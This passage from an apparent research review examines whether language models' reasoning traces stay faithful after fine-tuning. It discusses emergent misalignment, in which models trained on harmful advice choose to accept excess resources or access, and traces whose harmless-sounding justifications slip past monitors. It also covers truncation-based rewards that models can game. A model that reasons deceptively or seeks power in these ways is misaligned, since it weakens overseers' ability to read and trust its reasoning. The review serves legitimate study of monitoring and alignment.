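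One pair of Llama traces concerns a man with a painful, blurry eye. Before fine-tuning, the model described an ulcer in a photograph it could not see, took it as a sign of herpes simplex, and then chose herpes zoster. After fine-tuning on CosmosQA, it wrote ten steps that mostly repeated that the symptoms were serious and needed immediate attention, then chose herpes zoster again. Neither trace supports its answer, but a reader could spot the contradiction in the first.

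To measure causal use, Lobo and colleagues adapted three of Lanham and colleagues' tests. Each test alters the trace after the first $\alpha$ percent of its steps, with $\alpha$ at 25, 50 or 75, and computes how often the answer stays the same:

$$M(\alpha) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[a_i^{(\alpha)} = a_i\right]$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer to question $i$ after the full trace and $a_i^{(\alpha)}$ is the answer after the altered one. In the truncation and filler tests, a high $M$ suggests that the later steps didn't matter. In the paraphrasing test, another model rewords those steps, and a high $M$ counts in the trace's favor because the answer seems to depend on the argument rather than its wording.

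For Llama, fine-tuning on MedQA or CosmosQA generally raised $M$ in the first two tests and lowered it, on average, in the third. Lobo and colleagues interpret all three changes as a loss of faithfulness. They found the same decline on the medical and common-sense questions with both fewer and more trainable weights.

The results are not fully consistent. A model that ignores its later steps should also ignore a paraphrase of them, which would raise $M$ in the paraphrasing test. The fine-tuned model's answers may have become more sensitive to irrelevant changes in wording. The drop in quality may also explain the drop in causal use. If ten steps repeat one sentence, deleting nine removes no information the answer could have depended on. Without a control for the broken format, the truncation results don't show what the reasoning contributed.

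Llama's traces stayed more faithful after training on GSM8K than on MedQA or CosmosQA. Lobo and colleagues suggest that the latter two need less complex reasoning and so encourage overfitting. But GSM8K was also the only set with written steps, and the learning rate used for it was one-twentieth of that used for MedQA. Any of these differences could explain the result.

Fine-tuning hardly changed the GPT models' scores on these tests. Lobo and colleagues attribute this to larger models needing smaller weight changes to learn a new task. A simpler explanation for GPT-4 is that its answers already depended little on the written steps, since most of them stayed the same when three quarters of the steps were removed, even before fine-tuning.

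Lobo and colleagues saw their GPT-4 results as support for earlier findings that larger models write less faithful reasoning, but *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their steps more, regardless of how they were fine-tuned. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) also found that faithfulness often fell during training, in this case reinforcement learning on models that take images as well as text.

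### Harmful answers and the reasoning before them

Llama's repetitive traces are visibly bad, but a trace can also stay fluent while the conclusions it supports change. The clearest experiments on this use harmful training data. Betley and colleagues had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to general behavior emergent misalignment.

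In *Thought Crime* (2025), Chua, Betley, Taylor and Evans turned off Qwen3-32B's reasoning and trained the model on medical advice that was harmful in ways that are easy to miss. For the tests they let it reason again, and it still gave misaligned answers. The trace before such an answer often gave a harmless-sounding justification, and a monitor (another model that reads traces for signs of misbehavior) failed to flag it. The effects were much weaker in a model with eight billion weights. Kaplan (2026) summarizes and extends the experiment in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*.

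Chua and colleagues trained only on entirely correct or entirely harmful advice, and they didn't test the same fine-tuned model with reasoning off. Their experiment therefore shows that the harm can appear in answers the model gives after reasoning, but not whether reasoning reduced or increased it.

Kaplan addressed both gaps using a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. He fine-tuned it on answers without reasoning to 6,000 medical questions, and varied the share of harmful answers from none to all. The main test had 180 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would accept more resources or access than its task needed. A reply counted as aligned only if it declined without hedging.

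The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of aligned answers compared with the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice. The last column is calculated from Kaplan's figures.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Expected with reasoning on, given an equal change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −4.7 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| 50% | −15.0 | −0.9 | −5.2 |
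| 75% | −30.4 | −1.2 | −12.4 |
| 90% | −36.1 | −8.7 | −15.7 |
| 100% | −42.9 | −12.1 | −20.4 |

With reasoning on, the model looked unharmed until harmful answers made up 90% of its training data. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the share grew. The gap was just as plain on new medical questions, the very task the model had trained on. After training on harmful answers only, it gave harmful advice 54% of the time with reasoning off and 7% with reasoning on. (Both figures are too low, because the model that scored the advice recognized only 77% of answers known to be harmful.)

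Part of the gap on self-interest comes from the percentage scale. Reasoning made every version of the model more aligned, including the one trained on correct advice, which scored 87.8% with reasoning off and 96.6% with it on. Near the top of the scale, the same underlying change lowers the score by fewer points. Kaplan acknowledges this ceiling effect but considers it too small to explain a 30-point drift.

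The last column estimates its size. Suppose that harmful training multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by the same factor in both modes. With $p$ for the aligned rate with reasoning off, $q$ for the rate with reasoning on, and the subscripts 0 and $h$ for training with no harmful answers and with a harmful share $h$,

$$\frac{q_h}{1-q_h} = \frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\cdot\frac{p_h/(1-p_h)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

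At 75% harmful, the odds of an aligned response with reasoning off fell from 7.2 to 1.35, a factor of 0.19. If the same factor applied with reasoning on, the odds would fall from 28.4 to 5.3, and the aligned rate would drop 12.4 points to 84.2%. The observed drop was 1.2 points. On this assumption, the ceiling accounts for roughly 60% to 75% of the gap between the modes. That is more than Kaplan allows, but the rest of the gap is still a real protective effect of reasoning.

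The figures with reasoning on probably make the model look slightly better than it is. The fine-tuned models still wrote reasoning traces, unlike Qwen3-8B on chemistry in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, but they often reasoned until they ran out of tokens. Kaplan discarded those attempts and asked again. In a separate run, he cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, and the drop at 75% harmful was 4.4 points. Measurements of an unchanged model also varied by up to three points between servers.

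### What a reader of the traces would have noticed

Kaplan used the same classifier to score the answers and the last 4,000 characters of each trace. Readers can calculate the overlap between the two sets of labels from the percentages and counts he gives.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Replies | Misaligned answers | Misaligned answers after a misaligned trace | Misaligned answers after an aligned trace | Aligned answers after a misaligned trace |
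|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 350 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 75% | 349 | 17 | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| 100% | 335 | 52 | 30 | 22 | 5 |

Misaligned traces rose from 10 of 350 after fine-tuning on correct advice to 35 of 335 after fine-tuning on harmful advice. The training data contained no traces, so fine-tuning on answers alone changed what the model wrote in its reasoning.

After fully harmful training, judging each reply by its trace would have caught 30 of the 52 misaligned answers and raised five false alarms. In the other 22 cases, the trace took the aligned position and the answer was inconsistent with it. Kaplan checked his classifier only on answers, and he calls this analysis exploratory and coarse. After training on correct advice, half of the few misaligned answers also followed an aligned trace, so some of these mismatches may be labeling errors or ordinary slips.

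The 30 cases that such a reader would catch probably include harmless-sounding justifications. The classifier sorted traces by their position, so it would count a polite argument for accepting extra access as misaligned. Such a trace would be harder to catch with a monitor that looks for bad intentions, because it may not contain any.

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) compared ways of predicting from a model's reasoning trace whether its final response would be unsafe. Humans, strong language models and text classifiers judged the trace's text, which often misled the humans and text classifiers. A simple linear classifier that used the model's internal activity during the trace predicted better than any of the text-based methods.

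Some traces are much more revealing. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3-mini with reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice or insecure code. The original model often mentioned in its traces that it was answering as ChatGPT. The models rewarded for bad advice sometimes wrote that they were playing someone else, such as "AntiGPT" or an "edgy persona", and did so on far more prompts than models rewarded for good advice. Unlike answer-only fine-tuning, this training also reinforces the model's own traces, so the results don't show how often answer-only fine-tuning produces such admissions.

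### A changed character or a trace fitted to the answer

Two explanations could account for misaligned reasoning in traces that no loss scored. Training on harmful answers may change the model's general character, which then shows in whatever it writes, including the trace. Or the training may only make certain bad answers more likely, and the model then writes a trace that leads to the answer it already favors.

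The shared weights make a change of character possible. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls it "parametric spillover" when training on outputs carries over to the reasoning in this way. The best direct evidence comes from the models' internal activity. Wang and colleagues broke GPT-4o's activity into about two million features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts, and looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. One represented a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

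*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that misaligned models also describe themselves differently, stating harmful intentions significantly more often than the original models did.

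The change is uneven, however. In a preliminary run with reasoning on, Kaplan tested seven dispositions and found no detectable change overall after fully harmful training, although self-interest worsened by about 18 points. He also measured internal activity associated with power-seeking. Training on correct advice shifted this measure without worsening the model's behavior on self-interest, and harmful content added a further shift about half as large. A shift in such a measure is therefore weak evidence of a worse character. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is also sensitive to superficial properties of the training data. For example, an apparently instant recovery depended largely on response length.

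In Kaplan's experiment, switching reasoning back on removed most of the harm from fine-tuning, which suggests that traces do more than lead up to answers the model already favored. When 75% of the training data was harmful, aligned answers fell by 21 points with no reasoning and by 5 points with 256 tokens of it, though that limit usually cut the model off before it had finished. In another run, the drop was 23 points with no reasoning, 5 with the model's own reasoning, and about 15 when rows of dots or a repeated sentence of the same length replaced that reasoning. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the model wrote, though Kaplan is less sure that the filler helped at all.

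Other experiments also show that the content of a trace can influence the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), three reasoning models normally included certain items in over 99% of responses. Inserting hints into their traces lowered that share by 73 to 92 percentage points.

When the model still gives the bad answer after reasoning, it may have fitted the trace to that answer, since these may be the cases where it favored the answer most strongly. But a harmless-sounding justification is weak evidence of fitting, because the training answers were harmful advice that could pass for good advice. A model that learned to give such advice would plausibly reason in the same way, without intending to hide anything. An uneven change of character therefore explains the evidence better than fitting does, at least for the small model that Kaplan tested. Fitting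 could play a larger part in Qwen3-32B, where the effects were stronger.

Neither explanation accounts for how much better the answers were with reasoning on. Kaplan offers two possible reasons besides the ceiling. Reasoning may let the model's original safety training take effect again. Or fine-tuning may have mainly changed how the model behaves in no-think mode, because the training examples contained no reasoning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt contains cues that resemble its harmful training data. The absence of a reasoning trace could be one of those cues.

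The two modes are only partly separate, which would explain why some of the harm still reaches the reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B still averaged 4,062 tokens per competition mathematics problem with reasoning off, compared with 11,394 with it on. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), reinforcement learning in no-think mode made the same model's responses longer and more reflective, and moved its internal activity 56% of the way towards think mode.

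Kaplan proposes fine-tuning on the same harmful answers with reasoning included. If the gap between the modes then disappears, the absence of reasoning from the training data caused it. One could separate a changed character from a fitted trace by giving the fine-tuned model's traces to the original model and letting it answer. If the original model followed them to the same bad answers, the harm would already be in the reasoning. If it gave good answers, the harm would enter later, when the fine-tuned model writes its answer.

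## Keeping a model's own reasoning in the text but out of the loss

The models in the last two sections trained on text without reasoning traces, so they had no training in answering after one. A developer can instead include traces that the model itself wrote for the training questions and mask them in the loss. *Why2Speak*, by Mendi and Bent, is the most direct test of this method.

### A choice between speaking and silence

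In the task, an assistant follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. The conversations come from *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-4 models to turn each of 16,000 Yahoo Answers questions into a discussion among two to six people, with an assistant that occasionally corrects an error, supplies a fact or draws several views together. The assistant should speak at only about 13% of these points, and in 86% of those turns nobody has addressed it by name.

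Qwen3-8B suits the test because the same weights can run in think mode or no-think mode. In both modes, the model ends its output with a symbol for either speaking or silence.

Plain accuracy would favor a model that never spoke, so Mendi and Bent use macro-F1. For each of the two actions,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of moments at which the model rightly chose the action, $FP$ the number at which it wrongly chose it, and $FN$ the number at which it should have chosen it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two values.

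The test set has 400 moments, and the published error rates imply that speaking is correct at 38 of them. The table gives the counts derived from those rates. The first row is calculated for comparison.

| Model | Mode | Macro-F1 | Spoke when it should (of 38) | Spoke when it shouldn't (of 362) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant silence | – | 0.475 | 0 | 0 |
| Base model | No-think | 0.096 | 37 | 358 |
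| Base model | Think | 0.536 | 16 | 84 |
| Trained on the decision token | No-think | 0.620 | 35 | 100 |
| Trained on the decision token | Think | 0.367 | 29 | 226 |
| Reinforcement learning, accuracy reward | Think | 0.520 | 23 | 119 |
| Reinforcement learning, accuracy and dependence reward | Think | 0.549 | 20 | 92 |

Without reasoning, the base model spoke at 395 of the 400 moments. With reasoning, it spoke at 100 and was right 16 times, so it scored only 0.06 higher than a model that never speaks.

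Mendi and Bent conclude that the base model needs its reasoning for this task, but the very low no-think score depends partly on their prompt, which describes the model as an "epistemic facilitator". Nama and colleagues used the prompt from *When2Speak*, which encourages restraint, to get a single symbol from Qwen3-8B. The model always stayed silent and scored 0.466. Without reasoning, the model seems to have no useful policy under either prompt, but whether it always speaks or always stays silent depends on the wording.

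### Training on the decision, with and without the trace

The simplest way to improve the decisions is to train on the decision token alone, with no reasoning trace in the text. This raised macro-F1 to 0.620, and the model recognized 35 of the 38 moments when it should speak. But when Mendi and Bent switched reasoning back on, the same model scored 0.367, well below the untrained model in think mode. Prompting it to reason, or starting the trace for it, lowered the score further.

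They call this a capability–auditability tradeoff. The model that makes better decisions writes no reasoning to inspect, while the model that writes reasoning misses more than half of the moments when it should speak.

For Qwen3-8B, the gap may be wider than these figures suggest. Nama and colleagues trained the same model on the decisions in their full training set, and it scored 0.739 on a much larger test set.

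The damage to think mode is less certain in a larger model. After training on the decision token, Qwen3-30B scored 0.713 without reasoning and 0.562 with it. The untrained model scored only 0.494 with reasoning, so the training may have improved its decisions in think mode, although Mendi and Bent count the result as the same degradation. That difference of 0.07 could be chance, since the figures come from just 200 moments.

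Masked training was meant to improve the model's decisions while preserving its written reasoning. Mendi and Bent trained on the base model's own traces, keeping only those that had led to the right decision and masking them out of the loss. The trained model still wrote reasoning on about 99% of the test examples, but its decisions didn't improve, and its best macro-F1 was 0.455.

Keeping only the successful traces explains the lack of improvement. On the test set, the same filter would keep 278 of the 362 silent moments but only 16 of the 38 speaking moments. It would discard the 84 interruptions and 22 missed opportunities, which are the cases the model most needs to learn from. The remaining examples give only a weak training signal because the model already predicts the right decision.

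Adding the hard cases is difficult because pairing a wrong trace with the right decision would train the model to contradict its own reasoning. Another option is to tell the model the right decision and ask for a trace that leads to it, but Mendi and Bent ruled this out because the trace would be a justification written after the fact.

A developer could also keep sampling until some trace leads to the right decision. How well this works depends on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. In the reinforcement learning described below, at a temperature of 0.8, all eight traces for a prompt earned the same reward about 15 times out of 16. With 16 traces at a temperature of 1.0, this happened only about 3 times out of 16. So successful traces probably exist for many hard moments. Mendi and Bent suggest repeated rounds of masked training on the model's own traces as a next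 step.

The comparison between the two kinds of supervised training is also confounded, because the direct classifier both lacked a trace in its text and trained on hard moments that the filter removed for the masked model. Isolating the effect of the trace would require training a direct classifier on only the moments that passed the filter.

### How a change in the mix looked like collapse

Mendi and Bent trained masked models on three mixes of examples, which differed in how many called for speech.

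| Training mix | Macro-F1 in think mode | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 0.536 | 0.637 |
| 13% speech | 0.455 | Not measured |
| 38% speech | 0.372 | Not measured |
| 50% speech | 0.357 | 0.66 |

Training on more speaking moments sharply lowered macro-F1, but AUROC on the balanced mix stayed about the same, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.74. This suggests the model could still tell speaking moments from silent ones about as well as before. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen speaking moment a higher score than a randomly chosen silent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Unlike macro-F1, it doesn't depend on the score threshold for speaking.

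A change in the threshold would produce this pattern. Suppose that speech is right at a share $\pi$ of moments in use but at a share $\pi'$ of the training examples. If a particular moment has a true probability $p$ of calling for speech, a model that learned the training mix perfectly would instead give it a probability $q$, with

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

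With $\pi$ at 13% and a balanced training mix, the first fraction on the right is 6.7. The model would then speak whenever the true probability exceeded 13%, instead of 50%. With the 38% mix, it would speak above about 20%. It would still rank the moments as well as before, but it would interrupt far more often.

Nama and colleagues had seen the same effect in a model that writes no reasoning. When they used reinforcement learning to train a Llama classifier on randomly drawn examples, it learned to always stay silent. They then switched to batches in which half the examples called for speech. After the switch, the model spoke in around 20% of the moments that called for silence, up from 4%, and missed around 20% of the opportunities to speak, down from 52%.

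The mismatch explains only part of the decline in the masked models. The score also fell on the 13% mix, which matches the share in use, from 0.536 to 0.455, although a figure caption in *Why2Speak* describes it as stable there. This drop is nearly half the size of the one on the balanced mix, and it leaves the model scoring lower than it would by always staying silent. Because the test set has so few speaking moments, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.025, so chance could account for some of the drop but probably not all of it. Without an AUROC for this mix, it's unclear whether the model became worse at distinguishing moments to speak from moments to stay silent or only changed its threshold for speaking.

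### When the decision can be read from the model's activity

Writing a trace on 99% of examples doesn't show that the trace affects the decision. Mendi and Bent tested for this effect by probing the model's internal activity and by editing its traces. They ran both tests on the base model and the reinforcement-learned models, and also probed the direct classifier. They ran neither test on the masked model, for which they report only how often it wrote a trace, its macro-F1 and the one AUROC in the table above.

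So the experiment shows that masked training on a model's own traces preserves the habit of writing them, but it doesn't show that the traces still play the same role in the decision. There is reason for caution, because Li and Debnath found banking traces that were well formed but contained only the answer. That shortcut seems less likely here because every training example had a real trace before the decision.

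The masked models' shift towards speaking has two possible explanations. The models might write the same traces as before but speak more often when a trace favors silence, which would make their traces inconsistent with their decisions. Or they might write more traces that favor speaking, in which case their traces and decisions would still be consistent. Reading a sample of the traces could distinguish these explanations, but the scores can't.

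Mendi and Bent trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict each audited model's decision from its hidden state at one position in one layer. They again report AUROC, this time to measure how well the probe predicts the decision.

| Model | Where the probe reads | Probe's AUROC | AUROC from the prompt's text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, think mode | Before the reasoning | 0.664 | 0.631 |
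| Base model, think mode | 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 | 0.631 |
| Base model, think mode | End of the reasoning | 0.976 | 0.631 |
| Direct classifier, no-think mode | End of the prompt | 0.997 | 0.621 |

The last column is the most important control. Some prompts make one decision more likely, and any classifier can pick this up from the words. If a probe does no better than a classifier that sees only the words, the probe gives no evidence that the model has already decided. Before the base model reasons, the probe's advantage over that classifier is 0.033, which is within the variation between data splits.

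Other controls guard against inflated probe scores. In the mixed test set, many silent examples came from a different kind of conversation than the speaking ones, so a probe could score well by recognizing the kind of conversation. Mendi and Bent therefore compared examples within the same kind. They also chose the best layer without looking at the test data, and trained probes on shuffled labels to measure the score expected by chance.

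A linear probe can read the direct classifier's decision almost perfectly before the classifier writes anything, so the method can detect early decisions. The base model's low score is therefore evidence that it has not decided before writing, although it could hold a decision in a form that a linear probe misses.

Mendi and Bent conclude that the base model forms its decision during the reasoning, and late. The 0.976 figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks. By the end of a trace, the model may well have written down what it is about to do, and the hidden state would reflect that text. This would also explain the jump in the last quarter. The text baseline covered only the prompt. Running it on the trace as well would show how much the probe detects beyond what the model has already written.

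The main result also comes from three-line contexts that Mendi and Bent reconstructed from the scenarios behind the conversations. On full conversations, the probe detected a modest signal before the reasoning began that the text didn't explain, but the decision was still much easier to read after the reasoning.

Other decisions appear to form earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service. Probes predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.90 before the model wrote its first word of reasoning, in two models and two sets of questions. When the researchers steered the model's activations towards the opposite choice, the model switched in up to 79% of cases, and its trace often contained invented reasons for the new choice. However, they kept steering while the model wrote its reasoning,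 so the switches don't show that the decision was final beforehand.

Esakkiraja and colleagues report no text-only baseline, and such a baseline could score high on tool calls. The prompt lists the available tools, so if none fits the request, a classifier might detect that from the text alone. Their result and Mendi and Bent's may therefore be closer than they appear from the scores.

The difference may also depend on how much a task needs written reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) compares four tasks in five models. Probes applied before any reasoning predicted the answers with an AUROC of 0.81 to 1.00 on three tasks, and 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where writing out the steps helped most. Qwen3-8B's decision to speak resembles logical deduction in this respect.

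Mendi and Bent also asked whether the reason given in a trace matches one the model represents internally. Each scenario calls for one of five kinds of contribution, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. Before the reasoning, a probe identified the right kind 51% of the time, compared with about 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the reasoning, the probe's accuracy had fallen to 34%. The model seems to represent the kind of contribution needed before deciding whether to make it.

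The reasons stated in the traces were of the right kind 38% of the time for the base model and 43% to 47% after reinforcement learning. This rise is hard to interpret, because two people who sorted the same 120 traces agreed on only 38% of them. When the stated reason was wrong, the base model's activity after the trace matched it better than the right reason, but its activity before the trace did not. Mendi and Bent conclude that models construct their reasons while writing. For the model trained on accuracy, though, the match with the stated reason was 51% both before and after the trace, so the evidence for this conclusion comes mainly from the other two models.

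### Separating the reasoning from its format

Probes show what information is present in the model's activity, but not which information the model uses. To test this, Mendi and Bent edited the base model's traces and counted how often the decision changed.

Cutting the trace at the halfway point changed 27.7% of decisions, while neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Nearly all the changes were from staying silent to speaking, as one would expect if breaking the format pushes the model towards its no-think behaviour.

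The difference between the two rates measures the effect of the content:

$$D = P(\text{filler changes the decision}) - P(\text{truncation changes the decision}) = 0.403 - 0.277 = 0.126$$

Having the first half of the real reasoning instead of filler preserved the original decision in about 13 more cases out of 100. Mendi and Bent compared the two edits on the same examples, and a gap this large would almost never arise by chance ($p = 7 \times 10^{-8}$). (One passage in *Why2Speak* describes the filler as replacing only the removed half. The comparison isolates the reasoning's content only if the filler replaces the whole trace, as another passage has it.)

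This is the effect of the first half alone. If the decision forms near the end, as the probes suggest, the second half may have a larger effect, but this test can't separate the effect of its content from the disruption caused by removing it. The test also provides little evidence about decisions to speak, because the edits push the model towards speech and those decisions rarely change, whether or not the reasoning supported them.

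Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found another way that format distorts such tests. Garcia gave models worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, with errors introduced into different parts. With Qwen2.5-3B, errors in the last third lowered accuracy by 76 points, which would normally suggest that the most important reasoning happens there. But when Garcia first removed just the line stating the answer, the same errors lowered accuracy by only 4 points. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer. The pattern also appeared in Qwen3-8B.

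A common alternative to editing is to measure how much each step raises the probability of the final answer. This doesn't work for Qwen3-8B's decisions, because the probability of the decision token is close to one whether the trace is real, corrupted or missing. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* similarly reports that measures comparing probability distributions become unreliable when the model is nearly certain of its answer.

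### Rewarding the model for depending on its trace

Reinforcement learning avoids one limit of masked training because the model can try decisions it would not normally make. Mendi and Bent used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at each prompt, each consisting of a trace and a decision, and the program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Training then makes attempts above the average more probable and those below it less probable.

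If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, none is above or below the average, and the group has no effect on training. This happens when the model is always right or always wrong. In the first runs, with groups of eight, only about one prompt in 16 had any effect. The hard cases that the filter removed from masked training therefore had little influence here either.

Mendi and Bent then raised the temperature, doubled the group size and trained for longer, so that about 13 prompts in 16 had an effect. Performance still leveled off at about the same level as before. They take this as evidence that the original runs were not simply too short. But they tracked progress on only 60 test examples, which would include just a handful of speaking moments, so they could have missed a moderate improvement.

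The model's behaviour did change under a reward that penalised missed opportunities to speak but not interruptions. It spoke at 32 of the 38 moments when it should have, but it also interrupted at 286 of the 362 when it should have stayed silent. It still wrote a trace every time. Like the change in the training mix, the new reward moved the threshold for speaking without improving the model's decisions.

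The other main experiment rewarded causal use directly:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\,(1 + 0.3\,d)$$

Here $d$ is 1 if shortening or emptying the trace changes the decision, and 0 otherwise. A correct decision earns 1.3 points if it depends on the trace by this test and 1 point if it doesn't.

Mendi and Bent trained three models with this reward and three with the accuracy reward, then measured the filler-controlled effect $D$ in each.

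| Training | Effect of the reasoning's content, $D$ |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.126 |
| Accuracy reward, three runs | 0.046, −0.070, 0.110 |
| Accuracy and dependence reward, three runs | 0.080, 0.110, 0.063 |

The dependence reward gave a higher average than the accuracy reward, but runs with the same reward differed so much that this could easily be chance. All six models scored below the base model. Mendi and Bent argue that experiments like this need several runs for each reward, because comparing only the first runs would have suggested that the dependence reward works better, while comparing only the third runs would have suggested that it works worse.

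They suggest that the reward failed because it had no filler control. Without one, a model can earn the bonus if breaking the trace's format changes its decision, whatever the trace contains. The problem is worse because an empty trace in effect puts the model in no-think mode, where it almost always speaks. Nearly every decision to stay silent can then earn the bonus, but a decision to speak hardly ever can. At least early in training, the reward amounts to 1.3 points for correct silence and 1 point for correct speech, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

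Rewards based on truncation can do more harm than this. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-4B on logic and number puzzles with several rewards for dependence on the trace. One rewarded the model when truncating its trace changed its answer. The traces shrank to an average of 350 tokens, compared with 1,890 under a reward for accuracy alone, and only 27% contained an explicit derivation of the answer. When a planted hint changed the model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in its trace 4.8% of the time, down from 20.2% before training. Yu and colleagues think a trace with little information leaves the model closer to guessing, so its answer is more likely to change when the trace does.

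Their alternative keeps every step and shuffles the order. For a trace $s$ and $M$ shuffled versions $\tilde{s}^{(j)}$, the score is

$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\tilde{s}^{(j)})$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after the given trace. A high score means that the answer becomes less probable when the steps are out of order. With this reward, traces kept roughly their normal length, 74% derived the answer and 34.0% acknowledged the hint. The model also became more likely to follow hints and less likely to decline questions it should not answer.

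The score is a limited measure of causal use. A frozen copy of the original model computes it, so it measures how that copy responds to the text, not how the model in training does. Shuffling also moves the line that states the answer, and Garcia showed that models can rely strongly on that line. The rise in acknowledged hints is better evidence because it comes from the trained model's own traces.

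*Faithfulness as Information Flow* changes the weight update but not the reward. In its most consistent method, only the trace positions contribute to the gradient, which removes the question and answer terms from the sum in the first section. The tests used arithmetic problems with a hint that was right three times out of four. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the answer came to depend more on the hint in the question than on its mention in the trace. With the modified update, the trace influenced the answer at least as much as the question did.

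The benefit carried over to a model that had trained on mathematics without hints. This model followed wrong hints about as often as an ordinarily trained model did. When it followed one, its trace contained the hint about 90% of the time, whereas this share fell during training in the ordinarily trained model.

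## Showing a student model its teacher's reasoning without training it to copy

The masked traces in Mendi and Bent's experiment came from the model itself. Singh and colleagues masked traces from a stronger teacher, which developers usually train a student to copy. They call their method EKLAV. (The closest relative is the method in *Masked Self-Distillation* by Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), where only a frozen copy of the model sees the trace and the student learns to match that copy's predictions.)

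The task is reranking, the second stage of a search. A fast method fetches about 100 candidates, and a slower model puts them in order. For text passages, the model reads one query and one passage, writes a trace and ends with "true" (relevant) or "false". The probability it assigns to "true" is the passage's score. For tables, the model reads up to 20 candidates together, writes one trace and outputs a ranked list.

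Singh and colleagues measure the rankings with nDCG@10, which gives more credit for relevant items near the top:

$$\text{nDCG@10} = \frac{100}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $g_i$ is the relevance of the item in place $i$, and $Z$ is the sum for the best possible order. If only one item is relevant, putting it first scores 100 and putting it third scores 50.

### Where the trace goes in the training text

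The teacher is DeepSeek-R1. Its passage traces come from *Rank1* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025), which supplies 386,336 training examples. The table set has 15,674. Singh and colleagues compared these layouts:

| Training | In the prompt | In the response | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Task | Whole trace, answer | Trace and answer |
| Answers only | Task | Answer | Answer |
| Masking only | Task | Whole trace, answer | Answer |
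| EKLAV, passages | Task, filtered first half of the trace | Second half of the trace, answer | Answer |
| EKLAV, tables | Task, whole trace | Answer | Answer |

At test time every student gets the task alone and writes its own trace.

For passages, a program splits the trace into sentences and moves the first half into the prompt as a hint. Before moving that half, it deletes any sentence that gives a verdict, which it recognizes by words about relevance and by phrases such as "is true" or "the answer is". If no sentences remain, the hint is empty. The program does not filter the second half.

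A sample trace from Weller and colleagues shows how much such a filter can miss. The query is which county Colton is in. The teacher writes that the passage names San Bernardino County, then that the answer is right there in the first sentence, and finally that the verdict should be true. The filter would delete the remark about the first sentence because it contains the phrase "the answer is". It would keep the remark that names the county, which contains no such phrase but still reveals the verdict.

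*RORA* (2024), a method for evaluating written explanations, checks for leaks more directly. It trains a small model to predict the label from the explanation alone, then finds the words that drive the prediction. Singh and colleagues report no comparable check on their hints.

### Masking alone did not help

They trained four models, three from the Qwen3 family and one from another, on passages. They tested the models on BRIGHT, a benchmark of searches that need some reasoning, in 12 domains from biology to coding. They ran the masking-only version on Qwen3-8B.

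| Model | Copying | Masking only | EKLAV | Domains where EKLAV beat copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.3 | – | 31.5 | 9 of 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.5 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 11 of 12 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 30.1 | – | 33.2 | 11 of 12 |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.5 | – | 34.7 | 10 of 12 |

EKLAV beat copying by two to three points on every model. Masking the trace and changing nothing else scored 1.2 points below copying overall and did worse in 10 of the 12 domains. So removing the trace from the loss, the feature EKLAV is named for, does not explain the gain.

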